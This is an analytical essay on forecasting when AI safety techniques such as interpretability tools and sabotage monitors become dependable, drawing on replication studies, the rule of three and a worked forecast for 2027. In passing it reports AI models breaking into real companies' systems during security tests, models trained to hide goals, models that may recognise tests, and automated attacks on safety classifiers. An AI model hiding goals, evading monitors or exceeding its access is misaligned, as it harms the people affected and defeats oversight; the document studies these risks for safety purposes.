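With equal weights on 3, 10, 20 and 50 tries, a good method produces at least three successes 88% of the time and a poor one 32% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2.7, which raises a prior probability of 25% to 48%. Averaging the four likelihood ratios from the table instead would be a mistake. It gives a ratio of 133 and a probability of 98%, because the most flattering possibility, that the authors tried only three cases, dominates the average.

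Even a small suspicion that the authors selected their examples greatly weakens the evidence. If the forecaster is 90% sure that the authors showed everything they tried and 10% sure that they picked from fifty, the ratio falls from 512 to about 6, and the probability that the method is good is 68%. Even at 99% sure, the ratio is only about 52. A believable statement that the authors drew their examples at random, like the one in Pan and colleagues' caption, is therefore worth more than several extra pictures.

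A forecaster can choose the weights by looking at how much freedom the authors had. Ioannidis (2005) argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that a finding is less likely to be true when researchers test more relationships with less preselection, when their designs, definitions and analyses are more flexible, and when more teams are pursuing the same result. In AI, a forecaster should give more weight to large values of k when a paper shows one layer of one model and gives no reason for choosing them.

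Published examples are weaker evidence when one team picks its best results than when many teams compete and only the successful ones publish. If one team makes sixty attempts and shows its best three, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. If twenty teams make three attempts each and only a team with a perfect score publishes, the ratio is about 50, because a poor method rarely succeeds three times out of three, even with twenty chances. Forecasters should therefore worry more about many unpublished results in one laboratory than about unseen rivals who made a few attempts each.

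### Where the 10% comes from

The poor method's success rate has so far been an assumption, but a control test can measure it, for example as the share of random networks that give a convincing result. The probabilities below again start from 25% and assume that a good method works 80% of the time.

| Convincing results in the control test | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
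| 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% | 96% |
| 10% | 99% | 83% | 51% | 27% |
| 60% | 44% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If random networks almost never produce a convincing picture, three good ones out of fifty are still strong evidence that the method has found something. This is a numerical version of Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure. But if random networks produce a convincing picture 60% of the time, even three out of three, without cherry-picking, is weak evidence. Guided backpropagation did even worse on ordinary digits, so readers could not have judged from any number of attractive maps whether the network had learned anything.

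The same control works for claims about improvement. *Phantom Gains* (2026) audits methods for training a language model on its own answers, and compares their results with those of a frozen model, which cannot improve because its weights never change. Under one way of counting, the researchers would have credited a training method with expanding the model's abilities on 14.3% of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The comparison with the frozen model showed that this way of counting was unreliable. The researchers ran the check on records they already had.

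### Starting from a survival rate

The starting figure of 25% is also a guess. Forecasters can sometimes base it on a survival rate, the share of published claims that kept roughly their reported strength when somebody retested them.

Raw shares from small samples are risky. If none of three claims survived, few people would put the next one's chance at exactly zero. Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, handles this by adding one imaginary survivor and one imaginary failure:

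estimated survival rate = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Here n is the number of claims and s is the number that survived. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the forecaster considers every survival rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before seeing any cases. With no cases, it gives 50%.

Athalye and colleagues found that two of nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference held up, so the rule gives the next defence a 3 ÷ 11, or about 27%, chance of holding up. This estimate is rough, because even on the rule's own assumptions there is a 90% chance that the underlying rate is anywhere between 9% and 51%. Seven of the nine defences also shared a weakness, obfuscated gradients, so the nine results were not independent. One of the two survivors gave so little protection that a stricter forecaster would count only the other, which lowers the estimate to 18%.

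The choice of reference class matters more than any of this. The rule gives 7% when applied to Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen defences, none of which survived, and 73% when applied to Croce and Hein's 49 models, 36 of which came within ten points of their reported accuracy. If only its inventors have tested a new defence, using an attack they designed, the ICLR figure seems the best starting point of the three because it comes from a census. If the new defence is a variation on adversarial training, Croce and Hein's models are a closer match.

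Forecasters can easily discount twice for the same weakness. For example, a forecaster might start from 27%, notice that the new defence was tested against an attack its developers chose, and cut the figure to 13%. But the nine defences were tested the same way, and the 27% already reflects how they fared.

The opposite mistake is to start from the survival rate of published claims and then multiply by the likelihood ratio for three good examples. If every paper in the reference class had good examples, having them does not set the new paper apart. The ratios in the first table apply to a pre-publication probability, which should account for all the ideas that researchers tried and abandoned. A forecaster who starts from the survival rate should adjust it only for how the new paper differs from the others, such as an attack run by an outside team.

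### Replication in other sciences

Researchers in other sciences have re-tested far more claims. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled results from four projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and social science. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) repeated laboratory experiments from high-impact cancer papers. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) looked for later, stronger studies of treatments tested in medical studies with more than 2,000 citations.

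Three more papers reported replication results in 2026. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and 291 co-authors drew claims at random from 54 journals, then retested those for which they could find the resources and a willing team. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative had 56 laboratories repeat common experiments. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, by Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, covered classic findings that students and early-career researchers had retested.

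| Field | Claims re-tested | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, papers from 2008 | 97 | 36% |
| Classic social psychology and decision-making | 28 | 57% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 164 papers | 49% |
| Cancer biology | 97 positive effects | 43% |
| Brazilian biomedicine | 45 experiments | 20% to 44% |
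| Highly cited clinical studies | 24 | 83% |

For most rows, a claim counted as holding up if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of success to their replications and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the definition. The highest rate came from combining the new data with the original data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself.

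In the cancer project, some of the original papers supported an effect with measurements and others only with a representative image. Fourteen of the 22 effects shown only with an image held up, compared with 42 of the 97 shown with measurements. The difference doesn't clearly show that images did better, because several effects often came from one paper. Counted by paper, 3 of 8 held up for images and 8 of 19 for measurements. The sample is small, but it doesn't support a special penalty for images in a field where researchers choose both the images and the measurements they report.

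Applying these percentages directly to AI would be a mistake, because an AI claim can fail in ways that replication would never reveal. Replication tests whether repeating an experiment gives the same result, and for most of the interpretability cases it would. Anyone can redraw the guided backpropagation map and get the same picture, but a random network gave the same picture too. As Errington and colleagues put it, a finding can be replicable and invalid at the same time.

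Inflation is typically smaller for ordinary machine-learning scores. *EasyResearch* (2026) reports that two common errors in programs that sort rows of data into classes together overstated accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points on public data from seven fields. The errors were using test rows to help prepare the data and reporting the score of whichever model did best in a comparison. Croce and Hein's models typically lost a similar amount, about four points, and most of them also started with a real measurement.

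### Claims that nobody re-tested

The 83% for clinical studies is based on 24 of the 89 that qualified, 20 of which held up. For the other 65, Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues found no later study good enough to count. Counting those 65 as failures would give 22% (20 of 89), and counting them as successes would give 96%. The data alone are consistent with any figure in that range. The 24 tested studies were also not typical of the 89, since they included all seven early-stage trials but only 17 of the 81 randomised trials.

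Cancer biology has a similar gap. Errington and colleagues planned 193 experiments and completed 50, partly because the original papers left out details and the data were unavailable. Those obstacles are a fair criticism of the papers, but the 143 unfinished experiments are not failed replications. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported the two most alarming success rates in this field, 25% and 11%, but they gave very little information about which studies had failed or how they had tested them, so forecasters should discount those figures too.

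The lack of a re-test should change the probability that a method works only if methods that work are more or less likely to go without one than methods that don't. For a tool published last month, the lack of a re-test is not evidence either way, because nobody has had time to re-test it, whether it is good or poor. The absence of reported failures is mild evidence that a method works if it has been popular for years and anyone can run it.

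Leaving out a result that would have been easy to measure is a little more informative. If 80% of papers on poor methods omit an obvious baseline and 60% of papers on good ones do, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and lowers a 25% probability that the method is good to 20%. The 80% and 60% are invented, but the true rates would have to be much further apart before a missing baseline justified dismissing a method.

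### The winner's curse

Even when a claim holds up, the effect tends to be smaller than first claimed. Results that people notice because they are large tend to be larger than the truth, which is called the winner's curse. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives an example in which researchers test a treatment on 33 people per group, and the true difference between the two groups is small, at 0.20 standard deviations.

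With groups of that size, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.25, so it must be about 0.49 or more to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A measurement of 0.20, the true effect, would be insignificant and might never be published. The researchers have roughly a 12% chance of a significant result, and any significant result in the right direction overstates the effect by a factor of at least 2.4. Leaving disappointing results unpublished is therefore enough to exaggerate the effect in the published research, even if nobody cheats.

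The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls a surprising estimate towards what similar studies normally find:

shrunk estimate = m + B(x − m), where B = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here x is the reported effect, s is its standard error, and m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the true effects in similar studies. Suppose m is zero and τ is 0.25. For a reported effect of 0.50 with s also about 0.25, B is one half and the estimate shrinks to 0.25, close to the true effect. With 330 people per group, s would be about 0.08 and B about 0.91, so the same reported effect would shrink only to 0.46.

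The size of the test determines much of the discount. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) stresses that significant results exaggerate an effect most when the study had little chance of detecting it, and warns that researchers often use exaggerated results from small pilot studies to plan larger trials. An AI benchmark with 40 questions can exaggerate progress in the same way, especially if researchers tried several versions of their method and reported the best.

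Forecasters should also shrink an estimate only once. *Meta-analysis with a single study* compares raw and shrunken estimates in a large set of simulated trials. Among statistically significant results, the raw estimates were too large by 0.21 on average, and the shrunken ones were too small by 0.01. Cutting the shrunken estimates again to allow for selection would have made them worse.

Effects shrink by very different amounts when studies are repeated. In Tyner and colleagues' project, the median correlation fell by more than half, from 0.25 to 0.10. In cancer biology, the median effect was 85% smaller on repetition. In the highly cited clinical studies, effects did not shrink systematically, and the original effects were on average 1.03 times the later ones. A forecaster who halved every claim would have discounted the cancer papers too little and the clinical ones far too much.

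Strong results can also shrink less than weak ones. *The projack* describes a search through 480,000 genetic markers for links to the skin disease psoriasis. When researchers re-tested ten of the leading markers on a larger sample, every link was weaker than first reported, as expected from the winner's curse. But the strongest, which had been far above the noise, weakened comparatively little.

Shrinkage corrects for luck, but not for a test that was too easy. When Croce and Hein re-tested defences against adversarial images, most of the highest accuracies collapsed, because weak attacks had inflated them. A larger test set would have given the same wrong answer more precisely, and with such a small standard error, the shrinkage formula would have barely changed the figure. Before shrinking anything, a forecaster has to ask whether the test could have detected a failure.

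### Predicting which findings will hold up

Experts can do some of this by judgement. Gordon and colleagues pooled four replication projects in which researchers made forecasts before the results were public. The researchers first estimated each finding's chance of replicating in a survey, then traded contracts that paid out if it did. The market price served as the group's probability. If a probability of 50% or more counts as predicting success, the markets predicted about 73% of the 103 results correctly and the surveys about 66%. Always predicting failure would have been correct for 51%.

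The forecasters were also too optimistic. Market prices implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, and 49% did. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' study of 28 classic findings, prices implied 70%, and 57% replicated. The gap was 13 or 14 points in both cases, so someone using such a market for social science would do well to subtract about that much from the average price. Prices in the later study were also somewhat worse at predicting which findings would replicate. Their correlation with outcomes was 0.43, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data.

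Forecasting methods are subject to the winner's curse as well. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates and were right about 84% of 25 claims. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, reports median accuracy across several scoring methods of 68% for structured groups and 73% for markets, tested on 37 replications. The Center for Open Science's announcement of the results, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives 76% and 78%, the figures for the best-performing metrics.

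Automated forecasts have been less reliable. Three systems built for the same programme could not consistently predict which claims would replicate. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition. It scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

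None of the ten teams beat a score of 0.25 in the first round, but all fifteen did in the second. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median chance of ranking a claim that replicated above one that failed to replicate rose from 53% to 66%. That is still below the 76% that Mody and colleagues report for both human methods. In the third round, only eight of fifteen teams beat the baseline, even though the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* counts only each team's best model, picked after the outcomes were known.

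The models' ratings still separated stronger claims from weaker ones in that round, with 61% of claims in the top fifth replicating, against 29% in the bottom fifth. But their probabilities were too high. The teams had learned from earlier rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, and the new claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, where 46% did. The Center for Open Science suggests that this explains part of the decline, and cautions that the round had only 41 claims. If such a small change of reference class can spoil a forecast, a forecaster who applies the 27% for image defences to monitors for language models should expect a much larger error.

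## From a discounted claim to a date when a technique can be relied on

After discounting a claim, a forecaster has a probability that a method works. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model also needs to know whether the method works often enough, and if not, when it will. A monitor that catches most attempts at sabotage would be a good research result, but a company that runs millions of AI agents might still be unwise to depend on it.

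A technique is dependable if tests in conditions like those it will be used in show that it fails rarely enough to base a deployment decision on it. The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the technique has to work and how much harm each failure does. Suppose a company's agents attempt something harmful 200 times a year. A monitor that misses 6% of the attempts lets 12 through each year, while one that misses 0.1% lets one through about every five years. Letting 12 through each year is tolerable if the worst an agent can do is waste an afternoon of computer time, but even one every five years may be too many if an agent could leak the company's most capable model.

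### The rule of three

A technique that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation, called the rule of three, is inaccurate for very small samples, so the table gives exact solutions to the equation.

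| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A monitor announced as catching 50 out of 50 planted attacks might still miss about one attack in seventeen. To show that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000, its developers need to test it on about 3,000 attacks without a miss. If it misses one, they need about 4,700 attacks, and if it misses two, they need about 6,300.

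To be likely to pass, the monitor also has to be much better than the standard requires. One that misses 1 attack in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If researchers write 3,000 prompts by filling in 30 templates, they may learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The trials also need to use new cases, because a team that repairs its monitor after each miss and reruns the same attacks will eventually get a clean record, even if the monitor still misses new attacks. And the rule only limits the average failure rate, so no number of random trials can replace an adaptive test.

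### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

To measure how often a detector misses deceptive models, researchers need deceptive models to test it on, and they have very few real ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how rare serious cases can be, even when the misconduct leaves obvious traces. During security tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It then found a fourth among transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

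The four break-ins found in 481 million transcripts are the only cases available for testing a detector of such break-ins, and a detector that caught all four might still miss half of the next ones. They don't give a rate of misconduct, because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Testing a detector of deception is even harder, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four. A detector's miss rate is also only part of the problem, because the first search missed one incident by not covering the transcripts that contained it.

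More capable models won't necessarily make good examples easier to collect. If a model deceives people successfully, nobody labels the transcript as deceptive. When developers catch misconduct, they try to train it out. Even when a transcript looks suspicious, they may be unable to tell whether the model was lying, mistaken or role-playing.

Researchers can test a detector on models they have trained to hide a goal, as in the audits of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could produce 3,000 transcripts from one such model in a day. That would be a large sample for estimating how well the detector works on that model, but only one trial of whether it works on new models. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

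Ordinary use provides far more trials than any test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against blatant misconduct but much weaker evidence against misconduct that nobody would notice, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Such evidence also comes too late for anyone deciding whether to release the model.

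### From 98% to a driverless taxi

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brakes themselves. Twenty-five years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened a paid driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

The 98% measured only steering, on one trip, so it didn't show that the work was close to finished. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. The minivan had covered about a hundred-thousandth of that distance.

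By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, and its researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even with no deaths, that distance could only have shown that the death rate was below about 5 per 100 million miles, several times the human rate. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can measure their rate sooner. AI developers could likewise count a monitor's minor failures while waiting for evidence about rare ones, provided they have some reason to think the two are correlated.

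Self-driving cars are themselves a vivid example, often cited by people who expect technology to arrive late. People who expect it to arrive early could cite mathematics, where AI went from failing olympiad problems to proving famous conjectures in little more than a year. Forecasters therefore shouldn't add 25 years to the date of every demonstration. Testing a monitor is also much quicker than driving millions of miles. But a monitor's failures are harder to notice than car crashes, because a deception it misses may go undiscovered.

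Showing that a technique's failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so the evidence for the last tenfold reduction may take longer to collect than the evidence for all the earlier ones combined.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

Forecasters could estimate dates more confidently if they had a long record of earlier forecasts about safety techniques. They have hardly any, though they have a fair record of forecasts about what AI can do.

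In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs used to test defences against adversarial images), MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and a test of recognising actions in videos.

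The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and only slightly over 50% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. Progress was also much faster than predicted on MMLU and somewhat faster on the video test, but slower than predicted on robust accuracy.

Epoch AI has analysed a later survey, in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025. The median forecasts were much closer.

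| Forecast for | Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| June 2022 | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| End of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| End of 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
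| End of 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

The 2022 results are weak evidence that capabilities tend to arrive earlier than forecast and safety later. The contest included only one safety measure, and the result was less than four points below the forecast, within the range that forecasters had considered plausible. The MATH score was far outside their range, but it came from a paper released on the day the forecasts were due to be settled. With a deadline one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked much better.

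Later results suggest that the robustness forecast was too early rather than wrong. The 66.6% record, set in 2021, still stood at the deadline, but the leaderboard passed the forecast value of 70.4% in 2023.

The 2025 survey can't fill the gap, because none of its questions were about whether a safety technique would work. But its results are a reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of real-world outcomes. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

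### Safety goals with dates

Companies' own deadlines are another kind of record. Anthropic's safety policy now comes with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, many with target dates. GovAI, a research organisation, reports in its analysis of the policy, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that Anthropic describes the goals as "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it.

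In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of these goals, to become better at red-teaming (attacking one's own defences to find their weaknesses), ahead of its target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways past the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It built an automated attacker and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of classifier. The attacker matched the best human submission in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks to months.

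Unlike many vivid successes, this one has a strong baseline. But the 24 results are not independent, because they reuse the same eight questions. If one cautiously counts them as eight trials, the system could lose to the best human on up to 31% of new questions. Anthropic also judged itself whether the findings were substantial enough to meet the goal.

A forecaster should also consider the goal of the work. Anthropic succeeded in finding weaknesses in its classifiers faster, which is valuable and should lead to better classifiers, but it did not show that the classifiers rarely fail.

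Other goals have gone less smoothly. Anthropic moved the deadline for a prototype of extremely secure working practices from May to September 2026 to free resources for other security work. In October it considered the goal broadly achieved, although it had not focused on the matching physical security.

Anthropic has retired its alignment goal, the one closest to making interpretability dependable, while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. It had kept its published principles for Claude up to date and made interpretability an important part of its alignment assessments. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than intended. A check of a representative sample of training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic doesn't give the sample's size, so outsiders cannot use the rule of three to put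 an upper limit on the rate of missed problems.

These few cases fit what we would expect, since a company can often build a prototype on time by assigning more people to it but has less control over when a technique will stop failing.

### A worked forecast for 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. His prediction in the same essay was a bet that a mature diagnostic tool would exist within five to ten years if progress continued at the same pace.

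A forecaster first has to decide what would count as Anthropic meeting the goal. A generous reading of "by 2027" is the end of that year, about thirteen months away. "Most problems" means more than half. Suppose outsiders assemble 20 models, each with a different problem, and some models with none, and auditors using interpretability find at least 15 of the problems with few false alarms. A tool that finds only half of all problems would find 15 or more of these about 2% of the time, so this result would be good evidence that the tool finds most problems.

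That standard is far less demanding than a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. A tool that found 75% of problems would comfortably meet Amodei's aim, but few people would want to rely on it alone when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

The forecaster can now split the question into three steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. The figures below are illustrative, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

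- The best tool keeps its advantage when researchers add control tests and simple baselines: 0.6. Natural language autoencoders have led to real discoveries, but in one comparison they did no better than reading the transcript.
- It then holds up against adaptive tests: 0.4. This is higher than the 27% estimated from image defences, because a tool that only has to find most problems can afford to lose to some attacks.
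- It then reaches the required detection rate on enough different models by the end of 2027: 0.35. The existing benchmark has one model with one hidden goal, and there are thirteen months left.

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.084, or about 8%

The words "assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded" matter because multiplying the steps' overall chances can give the wrong answer. Suppose a tool that fails the control tests has only a 20% chance of surviving adaptive tests. The overall chance of surviving adaptive tests, whether or not a tool passed the control tests, is then 32% (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2). Multiplying 0.6 by that 32% would give 19% for the first two steps together, instead of the correct 24% (0.6 × 0.4).

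The 8% is also less precise than it looks. Raising every estimate by 0.1 gives 16%, and lowering every estimate by 0.1 gives 4%. Splitting a question into more steps also tends to push the answer down, because people are reluctant to write 0.98 for a step that is nearly certain. A forecaster who added four more steps at 0.8 each would reduce 8% to 3% without any new evidence about interpretability.

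### What METR's October review adds

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims, published its review of Anthropic's case that this risk was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

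A risk rating can therefore be low even when the techniques are unreliable. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter much whether the monitor would have caught it trying. That reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable, unless the monitor improves too.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test any of the tools. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is best treated as a well-informed opinion about the summer of 2026, not as a measurement of what interpretability can detect.

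Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of the same weaknesses, including the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than the company believes and that some misalignment appears only in circumstances that are hard to find.

The review still matters to the forecast, because an informed outsider would probably have been more confident in the results if Anthropic's tools had been close to detecting most problems reliably. Without the review and Anthropic's admission that its tools could not yet serve as a primary defence, 0.5 might have been a fair estimate for the last step, which would give 12%. The 0.35 estimate already reflects both, so lowering the 8% again because of METR's criticism would count that criticism twice.

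### If research goes twice as fast

The forecast so far leaves out a large uncertainty. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the field may make more progress in thirteen months than it used to.

METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that readers can't check all the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

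A simple way to allow for this is to double the last estimate in the forecast, from 0.35 to 0.7, which raises the total to 17%. But doubling the speed doesn't normally double the probability. Otherwise an event with a 60% chance would end up with a 120% chance. If success is equally likely in every month that remains, working twice as fast is like having the thirteen months twice over:

1 − (1 − 0.35)² = 0.58

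The total is then 14%. Over METR's range of research speed-ups, it runs from 10% at 1.3 times to 17% at three times. Simple doubling therefore gives about the same answer as a threefold speed-up.

Even the 14% figure holds only if the original 0.35 took no account of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July 2026. A forecaster who based the 0.35 on what interpretability researchers achieved this autumn has probably already counted some of the acceleration.

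The automated red-teaming system is a good reason to expect acceleration to help. It did in two days what had taken people weeks or months, and AI agents might similarly speed up the tests that interpretability needs, such as building models with hidden goals and auditing them. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) observes that research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments. This rules out the most pessimistic views about a compute bottleneck, but he warns that one could still appear later.

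But METR measured the speed-up in general capabilities, and interpretability may not benefit as much, because researchers still have no known correct answers to check explanations against. AI agents could produce explanations twice as fast without anyone learning which are right.

Faster research also means the tools have to work on more capable models, which can do more without writing out their reasoning and may be better at recognising tests. If that reduced the chance of surviving adaptive tests from 0.4 to 0.25, the total would fall from 14% to 9%, removing nearly all the benefit of faster research.

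Results would also go out of date sooner. If a thorough audit takes six months and a company releases a new model every three, the company will have released two more models by the time the audit is finished. If it releases models twice as often and the audit takes just as long, it will have released four. A technique could then be dependable for an old model but never for the newest one, so a forecast needs to state which model it is about.

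Anthropic shares some of this concern. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, because automated research could make progress outpace safety measures. It thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the target date for its broadest set of security improvements is 1 July 2027.
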